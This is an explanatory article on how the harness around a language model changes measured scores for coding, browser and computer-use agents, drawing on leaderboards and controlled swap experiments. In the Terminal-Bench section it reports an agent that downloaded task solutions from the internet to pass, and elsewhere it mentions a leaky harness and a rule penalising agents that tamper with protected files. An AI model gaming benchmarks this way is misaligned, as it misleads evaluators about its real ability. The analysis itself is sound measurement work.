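# How the choice of harness changes the measured performance of coding, browser and computer-use agents

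## What a harness is, and how coding, browser and computer-use harnesses differ

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text. It cannot open a file, load a web page or press a button on its own. An AI agent can do these things because the model runs inside a harness, sometimes called a scaffold. The harness is software that sends the model a task, carries out the actions the model writes in reply, reports the results back and eventually ends the run. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026), a study of coding agents, lists the contents of a harness as the system prompt, the tools and the context management that let a chat model work on a codebase. Anthropic's *Glossary* for its coding agent states that "Claude Code is the harness; Claude is the model inside it."

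Agent benchmarks count how many tasks an agent solves. They always test a model–harness pair, meaning one model running in one harness with fixed settings. Most readers want to know about the model, but the same model can score differently in another harness.

### The agent loop

Every harness discussed here runs some version of the same loop. Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a short run in which a user asks Claude Code to fix the failing tests for one file:

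1. The harness builds a prompt from the system prompt (standing instructions by the harness's makers), a definition of each tool, the user's request and the conversation so far.
2. The model replies with an action. Here it asks for the shell command that runs the tests.
3. The harness executes the command and adds the output to the conversation: three tests fail.
4. The harness sends everything back, and the model replies again. It asks to read the source file and the test file, then makes an edit and reruns the tests, which pass.
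5. The model replies with a sentence of plain text and no tool call, and the harness ends the run.

Whoever runs the agent can cap the number of turns. A cap of two would have stopped this run before the edit, and a benchmark would have recorded a failure even though the model was on its way to the right answer. Claude Code's loop has no cap unless the user sets one. Anthropic's documentation for controlling a desktop, *Computer use tool*, includes a sample loop that stops after ten turns by default.

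The model keeps no memory between calls, so the harness resends the conversation each time, and the conversation grows with every file and command output. Eventually it nears the limit of the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately small coding harness, does not shorten the history, and Liu and Han report that an attempt stops once the history outgrows the window. Claude Code first clears older tool outputs and then replaces the older conversation with a summary, which Anthropic calls compaction, so an instruction that appeared only early in the conversation may be lost.

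Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, built a harness with two thresholds for the size of the history. When the history passes the first, the harness moves bulky old tool outputs into files and leaves a short stub in place of each. If the history still exceeds the second, the harness has the model summarise the oldest events. It always keeps the system prompt, the task and at least the last two turns word for word.

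### The parts that can change a score

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides a harness into six components: an observation interface, a context manager, a control loop, an action interface, a store for state and files, and a layer for verification and permissions. Explaining a benchmark score calls for a slightly different list, closer to the settings that harness makers choose.

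- The system prompt may tell the model to run the tests before it finishes, or may leave that to the model. Some of it can come from elsewhere: when a request includes Anthropic's desktop tool, Anthropic's servers generate a system prompt specific to computer use.
- The tools fix what the model can do and how it has to phrase a request. One harness offers a bare shell. Another adds separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, each with arguments that the model must get right.
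- The format of tool results determines what the model learns from an action. After an edit to a Python file, the harness that Fan and colleagues built runs a quick check and appends any syntax errors or undefined names. In a harness without that check, the model finds out when the code fails.
- Context management decides how much of the early work is still in front of the model late in a long run.
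- Limits on steps, time and money cut off runs that might have succeeded. The unit matters as well. browser-use, a widely used browser harness, allows up to four actions in one step, so a budget of 20 steps permits 80 actions there and only 20 in a harness with one action per step, as Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *ComponentBench*, a benchmark of small web-interface tasks.
- The stopping rule covers everything else that ends a run, usually a reply without a tool call. Some harnesses also watch for an agent that is going round in circles. The one by Fan and colleagues inserts a reminder once the model has repeated an identical call too often.

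Two pieces of code outside the agent loop also affect the result. An adapter connects a harness to a particular benchmark, passing in each task and collecting the outcome. The benchmark's verifier checks whether the agent solved the task. This verifier is separate from the verification layer in Guo and colleagues' scheme, which consists of tests and permission checks that run while the agent is working.

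### One task through three harnesses

Coding, browser and computer-use harnesses use the same loop. They differ in observation space, which is what the harness shows the model at each step, and in action space, which is what the model may do in response.

Take a web shop that sells a blue mug for 12.00. The task is to raise the price to 14.50. After the run, a verifier looks up the mug in the shop's database and checks that no other product has changed. The three kinds of agent might go about it like this:

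| Agent | What the model receives | What the model sends back |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Text from a database query: `812, Blue mug, 1200` | `UPDATE products SET price = 1450 WHERE id = 812` |
| Browser | An outline of the page, including `textbox "Price" [ref_7]` and `button "Save" [ref_9]` | Set `ref_7` to 14.50, then click `ref_9` |
| Computer-use | A picture of the screen | Triple-click at (640, 410), type 14.50, click at (1180, 90), take a screenshot |

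The coding agent is a CLI agent, which works through typed commands, and it never opens the administration site. It spends most of its effort finding out how the shop stores its data. The output shows the price as 1200 with no unit, so the model has to infer that prices are in cents. If it writes 14.50 into that column, the mug goes on sale for about 14 cents. If it omits the condition at the end of the command, it reprices the whole catalogue. Saving a product through the site may also trigger other work, such as refreshing a cached copy of the price, which a direct write to the database skips. Customers then still see 12.00, but a verifier that reads only the database passes the run.

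The browser agent works on the page that a shop employee would use. Its harness converts the page into an accessibility tree, a text outline of the page's controls that browsers produce for screen readers and other assistive software, and tags each control with a reference. Anthropic's *Browser use tool* documents the format in the table. The model only has to identify the price box's reference, not its position on the screen. References become invalid when the page navigates or its structure changes materially, and the harness then has to return an error so that the model reads the page again. The outline stops at 50,000 characters, so on a very long page the model has to request a smaller part. Some controls have no useful entry in the tree, including anything drawn on a canvas and many elements inside frames from other sites. If the shop's price editor is one of these, the model must use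 a screenshot and coordinates instead.

The computer-use agent is a GUI agent, which works through the graphical screen, and it has only a screenshot to go on. It has to read the label, match it to the right box, estimate the box's position in pixels and judge from the next screenshot whether the change took effect. A decimal point can be a few pixels wide, which is why Anthropic includes a zoom action for small text. The documentation allows the harness to answer a click with a short text such as "OK", and a click on an empty part of the screen gets the same reply. Whatever the model types next goes wherever the keyboard focus is.

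The harness, not the model, causes some of these failures. Suppose the screen is 1512 by 982 pixels and the model accepts images of at most 1.15 megapixels, the limit for older Claude models. The harness must multiply each screenshot's width and height by √(1,150,000 / 1,484,784), or about 0.88, and divide the model's coordinates by the same factor before it clicks. A price box that appears at (640, 410) in the screenshot is really at about (727, 466). A harness that omits the division clicks 87 pixels too far left and 56 too high, perhaps on the field above, and the benchmark records a failure even though the model read the screen correctly.

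Both screen-based agents must also press Save, which the database command does not require. Guan and colleagues build this requirement into many of their tasks. In one, the page has three similar tables, one each for orders, invoices and payouts, and the agent must filter the invoices to late payments in euros. The agent gets no credit for choosing the right filters until it clicks the Apply button for the invoices table.

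Some designs fall between the text outline and the plain screenshot. Guan and colleagues run the same web tasks under several conditions. In the accessibility-tree condition, the model gets a screenshot and the text outline, and refers to a control by its identifier. In the Set-of-Marks condition, it gets a screenshot with numbered labels drawn on the controls, and refers to a control by its number. In the pixel condition, it gets the plain screenshot and must give coordinates. These three conditions share one harness, so only the observation and action spaces differ. The fourth condition uses browser-use, a separate harness with more tools, which the researchers treat as a reference point because it is not strictly comparable with the others.

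### Harnesses in use in late 2026

mini-SWE-agent comes from the Princeton and Stanford team behind the SWE-bench benchmark. Their package page, PyPI's *Mini SWE Agent*, gives the size of the agent class as about 100 lines of Python. The model has a single tool, the Bash shell. Each command runs in a fresh process, so a change of directory in one command has no effect on the next, and each step just adds to the message history. The team's earlier SWE-agent of 2024 relied on special tools and interfaces, which the team now considers largely unnecessary for stronger models. SWE-bench uses mini-SWE-agent as a common harness, the same for every model, on a leaderboard meant for comparing models.

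Claude Code is a native harness, meaning that the model's own developer ships it. It has a shell and separate tools for reading, writing, editing and searching files and for fetching web pages. It can start subagents that work in their own context windows and return a summary. It also inserts text that the user did not write. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* mentions project instruction files and a note when a file that the model read earlier has changed on disk. Since version 2.1.283, interactive sessions start in a mode where a classifier blocks risky actions without asking the user. OpenCode is an open harness of similar design. Liu and Han describe both as having typed file tools, long system prompts and automatic compaction.

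browser-use is a browser harness that works with models from different developers. According to Pydantic, whose agent library can delegate work to it, browser-use turns the live page into numbered elements, makes plans, detects loops and recovers from failed actions. By default, it includes a screenshot at every step, according to Browser Use's *Agent settings*, and highlights the interactive elements. It carries out a step's actions in order until the page changes, and the default number of retries is three. The harness also controls timing. Browser Use's *Browser settings* list a default minimum wait of a quarter of a second before capturing the page and a default wait of half a second for network activity to die down. A slow page could therefore reach the model half-loaded, and longer waits might change the same model's score.

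Anthropic's computer use tool is a native tool for desktops, but it is only part of a harness. The August 2026 version gives Claude 17 actions, including clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and taking a screenshot. The developer still has to supply the machine, run the loop, resize the screenshots and limit the length of the history. Limiting the history is a considerable job because each screenshot uses roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens (the units of text in which models read and providers charge), and requests with more than 20 images are subject to a stricter size limit. Two laboratories that both report using Anthropic's tool may therefore have built quite different harnesses around it, possibly with different action spaces. Anthropic's first example request includes a shell and a text editor alongside the desktop actions, and Claude typically uses them together. An agent with these tools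 could change the price of the mug without looking at the screen.

### The benchmarks

Seven benchmarks supply most of the evidence on how much such choices matter:

- SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which an agent must fix a reported problem in a real open-source code repository, and the benchmark's own tests decide whether the fix works.
- SWE-Bench Pro asks for longer and harder changes of the same general kind, across a more varied set of repositories.
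- Terminal-Bench sets complete jobs for an agent to carry out in a command-line terminal.
- Online-Mind2Web sends agents to live public websites to do everyday errands.
- WebArena uses self-hosted working sites, one of which is the administration site of a web shop.
- OSWorld gives agents tasks in ordinary desktop applications and checks the final state of the machine.
- GAIA poses questions to a general assistant, which may have to search the web, read files and combine several findings to answer them.

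### Confounds, and the question they raise

A confound is something that varies together with the thing under study and could explain the result by itself. Anthropic's desktop tool is an example. Through Anthropic's own interface, Claude Opus 4.6 works only with the older version of the tool and Claude Opus 5.5 only with the new one, so anyone who compares the two models on OSWorld through that interface changes the tool along with the model. Anthropic's *Build production agents with computer use* explains that the new version lets Claude take several actions per turn, while the older one took one per model call. If the newer model solves more tasks within a fixed number of steps, it may be more capable, or it may just have been able to take more actions.

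Comparisons between harnesses have the same difficulty. Complete harnesses differ in many ways at once, and Fan and colleagues point out that a performance gap between two of them does not show whether the cause was planning, tools, context management or the fit with a particular model.

When two scores come from different models in different harnesses, the share of the gap due to the model can depend on which harness is used to compare them. Suppose model A scores 70% in harness 1 and 65% in harness 2, while model B scores 68% in harness 1 and 60% in harness 2. The gap between A in harness 1 and B in harness 2 is 10 points. Comparing the models in harness 1 attributes 2 of those points to the model and 8 to the harness, while comparing them in harness 2 attributes 5 to each. Both calculations are correct. They give different results because switching from harness 2 to harness 1 raises B's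 score by 8 points but A's by only 5, which statisticians call an interaction. When there is an interaction, a measured difference between two models holds only for the harness in which it was measured.

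## Evidence from public leaderboards: one model, several scores

The most widely quoted evidence on harnesses comes from public leaderboards. When a leaderboard lists one model in several harnesses, readers can see how much the model's score changes with the harness. Many such comparisons exist, but few were designed as experiments, and the best-known ones look different when traced to their original sources.

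### SWE-bench Verified

In *Why benchmarking is hard*, a newsletter post from late 2025, Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks independently of the model developers, reported that changing the harness moved the SWE-bench Verified score of OpenAI's GPT-5 by up to 11 points and that of Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight Chinese model, by up to 15. Epoch's chart covers three harnesses, with scores between roughly 55% and 72%, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Epoch found that the harness affected scores more than any other part of the benchmark's setup, although the choice of API provider (the company that serves the model) can also change them substantially.

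According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, Epoch upgraded its harness, task environments and token limits together on 12 February 2026 and re-ran key models, whose scores rose significantly. Scores from before and after that date therefore reflect different environments and token limits as well as different harnesses. The page now labels the benchmark "Flawed". Later in February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead because SWE-bench Verified had become increasingly contaminated, meaning that its tasks or solutions may have been in models' training data.

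Guo and colleagues collected older SWE-bench Verified scores from public sources. GPT-4o ranges from 23.2% in SWE-agent to 38.8% in Agentless, a fixed repair pipeline with no agent loop. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranges from 33.6% to 53.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 varies much less, scoring 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, 77.6% in the far more elaborate OpenHands and 80.9% in Anthropic's own setup.

These entries don't establish that stronger models depend less on their harness, because they differ in other ways too. The lowest Claude 3.5 Sonnet entry is dated June 2024, four months before the model snapshot behind some of the others, so a newer version of the model may explain part of the 20-point spread. Opus 4.5 used extended thinking for its mini-SWE-agent score. At a medium reasoning setting, the same model and harness scored 74.4%, a drop three times as large as the gap between mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands.

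### Claude Opus 4.6 on Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, and an official submission attempts each one five times, for 445 trials in total. On 2 April 2026, qepo17's *Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), a post on a personal site, recorded the leaderboard's entries for Claude Opus 4.6 in six harnesses. The model scored lowest in Anthropic's own Claude Code, at 58.0%, and highest in ForgeCode, at 81.8%. The post cited this gap of almost 24 points as proof that the model is a commodity and the harness decides the result.

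Neither end of that range has held up well. *Meta-Harness* (2026), which describes an automated search for better harnesses, reports a failed attempt to reproduce ForgeCode's score from its public code. In a notice on cheating, the Terminal-Bench team reported that ForgeCode's agent had in several cases downloaded a task's solution from the internet and copied it into its own instruction file. The team changed the scores for those trials to zero. *ForgeCode / Claude Opus 4.6*, a record on the aggregator Codesota, shows 79.8% on 27 April. The two-point drop equals about nine of the 445 trials, so the rescoring could explain it. In their June analysis of the leaderboard, Guo and colleagues give a range of 58.0% to 76.4%, with the harness from *Meta-Harness* at the top.

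Flaws in the benchmark partly explain the lowest score in the range. On 6 May Terminal-Bench (2026) released version 2.1, which repairs 28 of the 89 tasks. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too few resources for a valid solution, and some had instructions that did not match their tests. Claude Code with Opus 4.6 gained 12.1 points, the most of any pair shown, which would put it at about 70%. If the 76.4% harness gained nothing from the repairs, its lead would shrink from 18 points to about 6, but it probably gained something, since most pairs did. The repairs hardly changed the overall order. *Benchmarks as Software*, by Buchanan, Linderman and Re, reports a rank correlation of 0.958 between the two versions across 19 agents.

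A July 2026 copy of the Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard has only 13 entries, all run by the Terminal-Bench team. Opus 4.6 is not among them, but six other models appear both in their developer's harness and in Terminus 2, Terminal-Bench's own terminal-only harness.

| Model | Native harness | Terminus 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 83.4% (Codex CLI) | 78.2% | +5.2 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 83.1% (Claude Code) | 80.4% | +2.7 |
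| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.9% (Claude Code) | 74.6% | +4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.7% (Claude Code) | 66.1% | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.7% (Gemini CLI) | 70.3% | +0.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.3% (Gemini CLI) | 74.4% | −8.1 |

Five of the six differences are about 5 points or less, well below the 24-point difference that made the benchmark famous among harness builders. Gemini 3.1 Pro leads its predecessor by 4.4 points in Gemini CLI but trails it by 4.1 in Terminus 2. Each score has a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so this reversal may be due to chance, but a reader who saw results from only one harness would have no reason to suspect that the order could change.

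Even larger gaps occur on version 2.1. Buchanan and colleagues report that moving an OpenAI model from Codex to Terminus 2 lowers its score by up to 29.9 points, and that a larger budget per task closes the gap. They conclude that the model scored lower in Terminus 2 because it ran out of time, not because it lacked the ability to solve the tasks.

Later tables add newer models but show a similar pattern. In Snorkel AI's copy, with entries up to September 2026, GPT-6 Astra leads with 87.4% in Codex CLI, and Claude Fable 5 scores 83.8% in Claude Code and 80.5% in Terminus 2. The benchmark's official instructions now refer to Terminal-Bench 4.1.0. The chart published with Terminal-Bench 3.0 lists each model in only one harness, usually the native one, so it can't be used to measure harness effects.

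### SWE-Bench Pro

Scale AI, which publishes SWE-Bench Pro, keeps a leaderboard of standardised runs on the benchmark's public set, which has 731 tasks according to CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Vendors also publish their own scores.

When reading such scores, it matters who ran the test. Future AGI, which sells evaluation tools, notes that one standardised result is lower than all three scores in a comparison by another vendor, which ranked its own agent first. Scale's leaderboard has no standardised results for many of the newest models. When Morph, which sells tools for coding agents, checked it on 14 September 2026, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had no standardised entry on the public set, so the only scores available for them were the developers' own, if any. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) runs every model on its own dashboard in Terminus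 2, so a "SWE-Bench Pro score" may now come from any of several harnesses.

### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Most of these comparisons combine results from different parties. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran their own in one place for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL), varying the model, the benchmark and the harness. (They call what surrounds the model a "scaffold" and use "harness" for their own test infrastructure.) They ran 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks, at a cost of about $40,000. The benchmarks cover coding, web navigation, scientific research and customer service.

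Any agent with a small standard interface can join, and the infrastructure then starts the machines, records every model call and adds up the cost. This removes many incidental differences between runs. It also gave the team a chance to find broken harnesses, which can fail silently and make a model look weak. A faulty harness can also make a model look stronger than it is. The team found in the logs that a harness for TAU-bench, the customer-service benchmark, had leaked data about the tasks, and threw out its results.

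Before building HAL, the researchers looked for existing scores for the models they evaluated and found that only two of the nine benchmarks had scores for four or more of those models with the same harness. For the other seven, a ranking based on published results mostly compared model–harness pairs.

Most of HAL's benchmarks have one specialist harness each. Without the leaky harness, only three benchmarks in the paper's design have two harnesses: SWE-bench Verified Mini, a small subset of SWE-bench Verified; CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce published research; and Online-Mind2Web. The two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified Mini are SWE-agent, built for repairing code, and a generalist that HAL's makers wrote to work across several benchmarks. A gap between their scores mostly shows how well a general harness handles a specialised task, and is little evidence of how much two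 good coding harnesses would differ.

### Separating the model from the harness

With enough overlapping entries, a statistician can try to estimate the contributions of models and harnesses from the whole table at once. *How good is your harness?*, a paper at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, does this for Terminal-Bench 2.0. The simplest calculation of this kind treats each score as a sum:

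score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + remainder

The three Claude models in the table above form a complete grid, so they can show how it works.

1. Average each harness over the models. Claude Code comes to 77.2% and Terminus 2 to 73.7%, a harness effect of 3.5 points.
2. Average each model over the harnesses. Fable 5 comes to 81.8% and Opus 4.7 to 67.9%, so the choice of model is worth up to 13.9 points.
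3. Predict each score from these averages. For Opus 4.8 in Claude Code the prediction is 78.5%, and the actual score is 78.9%.
4. Look at what remains. Here no remainder exceeds half a point, so Claude Code helps all three models by about the same amount.

The same sum does not fit the two Gemini models. It gives Gemini CLI an average effect of −3.9 points, but one model scores 0.4 points higher with Gemini CLI and the other scores 8.1 points lower. The large remainders indicate either an interaction between model and harness or noise. Because each pair has only one score, telling the two apart requires the individual trials or an estimate of each score's error.

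A real leaderboard also lacks scores for some pairs of harness and model, and a regression estimates them through chains of shared entries. If harness X ran with models A and B, and harness Y with B and C, then B links the two harnesses. If a harness appears with only one model, and that model appears with no other harness, there is no such link, and no calculation can separate the harness's effect on the score from the model's.

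*How good is your harness?* finds that picking the best harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0 raises the score about as much as picking the best model, and that some harnesses suit some models better than others. In the Claude grid, the choice of model affected the score four times as much as the choice of harness. The two results are compatible because the Claude grid contains two established harnesses, while the 2.0 leaderboard has 142 submissions from all kinds of teams.

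Guo and colleagues similarly report that, among 20 models with at least three harnesses on Terminal-Bench 2.0, the median gap between a model's best and worst score is 13.6 points. But this gap tends to grow with the number of entries. If scores follow a bell curve, ten entries will on average span 1.8 times as much as three, even if the harnesses' typical quality is the same. Changing the model can make a larger difference than any of the Terminal-Bench harness gaps above. On the same leaderboard, Codex CLI scored 49.6% with GPT-5 and 82.2% with GPT-5.5.

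In *Just a wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues analysed HAL's data after it had grown to 18 models. They first predicted accuracy from the benchmark and the logarithm of the cost, then found that adding which harness was used improved the prediction more than adding which model was used. The initial regression had an adjusted R² of 0.519 (the share of variation explained, with a penalty for extra variables). They measured accuracy p as ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives a rise from 94% to 95% nearly five times the weight of a rise from 50% to 51%.

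This result favours harnesses for two reasons that have little to do with their quality. First, most harnesses in the data appear on a single benchmark, so the regression can fit a separate harness effect to each benchmark, while each model gets one effect for all of them. Second, the regression enters cost first, and strong models tend to be expensive, so cost may already account for part of what the model contributes. The finding is about accuracy at a given price rather than accuracy alone.

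The same study has more persuasive evidence on interactions, because it follows individual models from one harness to another. On GAIA, switching from HAL's generalist harness to Open Deep Research, a specialist research harness, helped some models and hurt others. On ScienceAgentBench, which tests data analysis, the specialist harness made models more accurate and cheaper to run. Rankings barely changed on SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, but changed substantially on most of the other benchmarks. Switching from the generalist harness to SWE-agent raised some models in the ranking and lowered others, and some models solved fewer tasks in SWE-agent even though it was built for those tasks. In the most extreme cases, a specialist harness reached the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. Gundlach and colleagues caution that they measured all these effects against one generalist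 harness, and that a weaker baseline would have made the specialists look even better.

### How selection creates a harness effect

Submitters decide which models to pair with their harness, how long to tune it and which run to publish, and these choices can affect the published scores. For example, suppose models A, B and C each solve 60% of a benchmark in a plain harness, and all three scores are public. A company then builds a harness, Q, whose true effect is +6 points with A, zero with B and −6 with C, so its average effect is zero.

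The company submits only the pairing with A. It also runs the benchmark eight times with trivial changes to the prompt and publishes the best run. If scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of eight runs will average 2.8 points above the true value.

| Model | Plain harness | Harness Q |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60.0% | 68.8% |
| B | 60.0% | not submitted |
| C | 60.0% | not submitted |

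A regression on these four scores estimates Q's effect at 8.8 points. The fit is perfect, so the residuals show no sign of a problem. But Q's average effect is zero, its true effect on model A is 6 points, and someone who adopts it for model C will lose 6 points. Adding more entries selected in the same way would narrow the margin of error without correcting the estimate.

Tuning adds to this, because a team that keeps adjusting its harness to a public set of tasks may learn their quirks. Epoch AI warns of this risk when evaluators customise a harness for each model, and recommends a standard harness for comparing models. It would use products such as Claude Code to measure the most a model can do. Results can also be selected after publication. When HAL had run a model both at a high reasoning setting and with no setting specified, Gundlach and colleagues kept the more accurate run.

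Unequal budgets produce real score differences that are easy to misread. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) took Terminus-KIRA with Claude Opus 4.6, which scores 74.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, sampled five attempts per task and had another model pick one, which raised the score to 79.4%. On a leaderboard this would look like a harness 4.7 points better, although the main change was running five attempts instead of one. Even ordinary entries differ widely in token use. With Opus 4.6, Guo and colleagues found a median of 755,000 input tokens per trial in the *Meta-Harness* entry and 79,000 in Terminus 2.

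A regression can adjust for such differences only if someone recorded them. In the public Terminal-Bench logs that Guo and colleagues examined, 45% of trials have token counts and 15% have dollar costs. Even the person running the test cannot see some settings. Epoch AI notes that certain harnesses set or change the model's reasoning effort in ways an evaluator cannot correct. Submission logs also omit runs that a team decided not to submit.

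Leaderboard rules help with part of this. Terminal-Bench forbids changes to time limits, and in 2025 its maintainers had a company rerun an entry that had broken this rule (Terminal-Bench, 2025). They now require a full record of every passing trial. But the rules apply only to the submitted run, and since the tasks are public, a team can practise on them in private as often as it likes.

### When one team runs every pair

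Shi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index*, avoided selection by submitters by running every evaluation themselves. They ran eight models on 54 benchmarks, testing each model three times in Terminus 2 and three times in its native harness. Their regression gives each benchmark its own baseline and estimates model and harness effects across all of them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model effects span 0.451 and the harness effects 0.087, a ratio of 5.2 to 1.

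This result is far from the rough parity in *How good is your harness?*. Selection may explain some of the difference, and the choice of what to compare also explains some. The eight models range widely in ability, from GPT-5-nano to Claude Opus 4.6, while all four harnesses are serious products from established makers. Some of the benchmarks began as plain question-answering tests, where a harness probably contributes less. A team choosing between two frontier models for a long coding job faces a model gap much smaller than 0.451 and possibly a harness gap larger than 0.087.

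## Experiments that swap the whole harness around a coding model

Experimenters can measure how much a harness contributes to a model's score by replacing the whole harness and keeping the model and tasks fixed. Several teams did this in 2026. Each team ran every combination of model and harness itself, so no submitter could hold back weak results, although the team chose the harnesses, settings and scoring rule.

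*Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) made the widest comparison, with ten models. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (Zheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) used fewer models but ran every pair of model and harness three times. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) recorded tokens and types of failure as well as pass rates. *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) compared two native harnesses with a neutral one on private tasks.

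| Experiment | Models | Harnesses per model | Tasks | Runs per task | Largest gap for one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yao and colleagues | 10 | 7 | 274 | 1 | 39.2 (partial-credit score) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 3 | 7 | 350 | 3 | 24.3 |
| Vats and Golev | 2 | 3 | 50 | 1 | 8.0 |
| Arjmandi | 2 | 2 | 80 | 2 | 1.25 |

The gaps in the last column are not directly comparable, partly because they tend to grow with the number of harnesses compared. The two largest gaps also come mostly from one or two harnesses that did badly with one model.

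### What stays the same when the harness changes

Harness-Bench gives every harness the same task description and starting files in an isolated workspace, and applies the same scoring rules and 150-turn cap. Every harness must shorten the history once the context passes 200,000 tokens, but each does so in its own way. Each harness also keeps its original system prompt, tools, context management and error handling.

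Software engineering is only one of the benchmark's six categories of work. In one task, for example, the agent has to clean a set of sales data and report on it. The scoring gives partial credit. Each task has three to seven modules, with weights that add up to 1:

score = g × (sum of the weights of the modules passed)

Here g is 1 if the agent followed the safety rules and 0 if it broke one, for instance by tampering with a protected file. An agent that cleans the sales data correctly but fails the reporting module, which has a weight of 0.21, scores 0.79. Yao and colleagues also report a full-credit rate, the share of tasks in which the agent passes every module. That rate is closer to the pass rates of other coding benchmarks.

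Claw-SWE-Bench consists of 350 coding tasks based on real issues from 43 repositories. The task prompt, machine image, one-hour time limit and grading are the same for every harness, but system prompts, tool definitions, memory and stopping rules differ. Zheng and colleagues also block internet access and delete later commits from each repository's history, because agents could find the real fix there. Deleting these commits lowered Claude Opus 4.7's score by 8 points on the 300 tasks where they tested this.

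Vats and Golev standardised more, giving their three harnesses nearly the same system prompt and the same written advice on how to work. The harnesses therefore differed mainly in their tools, the context they load automatically and their retry logic. This may be one reason Vats and Golev found smaller gaps.

### Typical gaps and outliers

For nine of the ten models in Harness-Bench, scores in the best and worst harnesses differ by 5.0 to 9.5 points on a 100-point scale. Six of the seven harnesses rank first for at least one model. OpenAI's own harness, Codex, ranks fifth or sixth for the company's three GPT-5.6 models but first for both DeepSeek models.

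The tenth model, Qwen3.8-27B, scores 65.1 in OpenCode and 25.9 in Goose, an open-source agent. If model and harness effects were additive, Qwen would score about 50 in Goose, so the two interact strongly. In the logs, Yao and colleagues found Qwen calling tools that Goose does not have, nearly always one named `read` or `read_file`. Models in Goose are meant to read text files through the shell, as other models did. These calls occurred on only 33 of the 261 tasks inspected, so they can account for at most about a third of the gap. On some other tasks, Qwen made the key decisions but kept reconsidering the details and never wrote its plan to a file.

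Nanobot, a lightweight harness, had the lowest average score. In 38 of 237 inspected runs with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, its context management replaced a tool's output with a notice before the model had seen the output. In one of these runs, the model repeatedly read small pieces of source code and did not begin its fix until the 46th request.

Part of the 5-to-9.5-point range is probably chance, because each harness-model pair ran each task only once. If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the scores of seven identical harnesses will span about 4 points on average. To test whether matching harnesses to models helps, Yao and colleagues picked the best harness for each model on some of the tasks, then compared these choices with a single shared harness on the remaining tasks. Matching raised the full-credit rate by 2.5 to 2.7 points and left the average score almost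 unchanged. Someone who picks a harness from the results table should therefore expect a gain much smaller than the gaps between harnesses in the table.

Chance matters even more in smaller comparisons. Runta's *FrontierHarness Eval* covers twelve harness configurations with Kimi K3 on Runta's own platform, with 30 trials per configuration. Pass rates range from 50.0% (15 passes) to 66.7% (20 passes). If chance gave each total a standard deviation of 1.5 passes, the best and worst of twelve equally good configurations would typically differ by about five passes.

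Arjmandi tested the common belief that a model does best in its developer's own harness by comparing two developers' harnesses with deepagents, which works with models from several developers. Claude Opus 4.8 solved 48.8% of the tasks in Anthropic's harness and 50.0% in deepagents, while GPT-5.5 solved 55.6% in OpenAI's harness and 54.4% in deepagents. The 95% confidence interval for the Opus difference runs from 10.0 points in favour of deepagents to 7.5 points in favour of Anthropic's harness, so the study doesn't show that the two are equally good.

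The near-tie on Opus also averages two opposite results. The native harness trailed by 9.0 points on 61 tasks from private code repositories but led by 23.7 points on 19 programming-contest problems. Arjmandi made this split after seeing the data and presents it as exploratory, but a different mix of tasks could have changed which harness scored higher.

A different scoring rule could also have changed the comparison. Deepagents hit the 20-minute time limit in 32 of its 160 Opus runs. In 11 of those, the code already passed the tests, and the study counted them as solved. Counting every timeout as a failure would have put deepagents at about 43%, more than 5 points behind the native harness.

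### One harness, two adapters

The largest difference in Claw-SWE-Bench came from changing the adapter, which connects the harness to the benchmark, while keeping the model and harness fixed. Zheng and colleagues ran GLM 5.1 in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness. The model solved 19.3% of the tasks with a bare adapter and 71.2% with a full one.

The bare adapter places OpenClaw in the task's environment and sends it the task, and the model then has to write its solution as a patch. Each block of changes in a patch must start with a header that gives line numbers and line counts, followed by the changed lines and some unchanged lines around them. If the model miscounts the lines or misquotes one of them, the evaluator can't apply the patch, and even a correct fix counts as a failure. The evaluator couldn't apply 69.1% of the patches. Of the rest, about 62% solved the task.

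With the full adapter, the model edits the files directly. When the run ends, the benchmark's software produces the patch by comparing the repository with its original state. Fewer than 1.5% of these patches fail to apply.

The full adapter therefore raised the score by 52 points, more than twice the largest gap between harnesses in the same study. With GLM 5.1, OpenClaw ranks second of seven harnesses when all of them have full adapters, but it would have ranked last by a wide margin if it alone had used the bare adapter.

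This fault can't explain the 24.3-point spread, because all seven harnesses in the main comparison use the same patch collector. But each harness also needs its own adapter code, and a subtler mistake there would look just like a weak harness.

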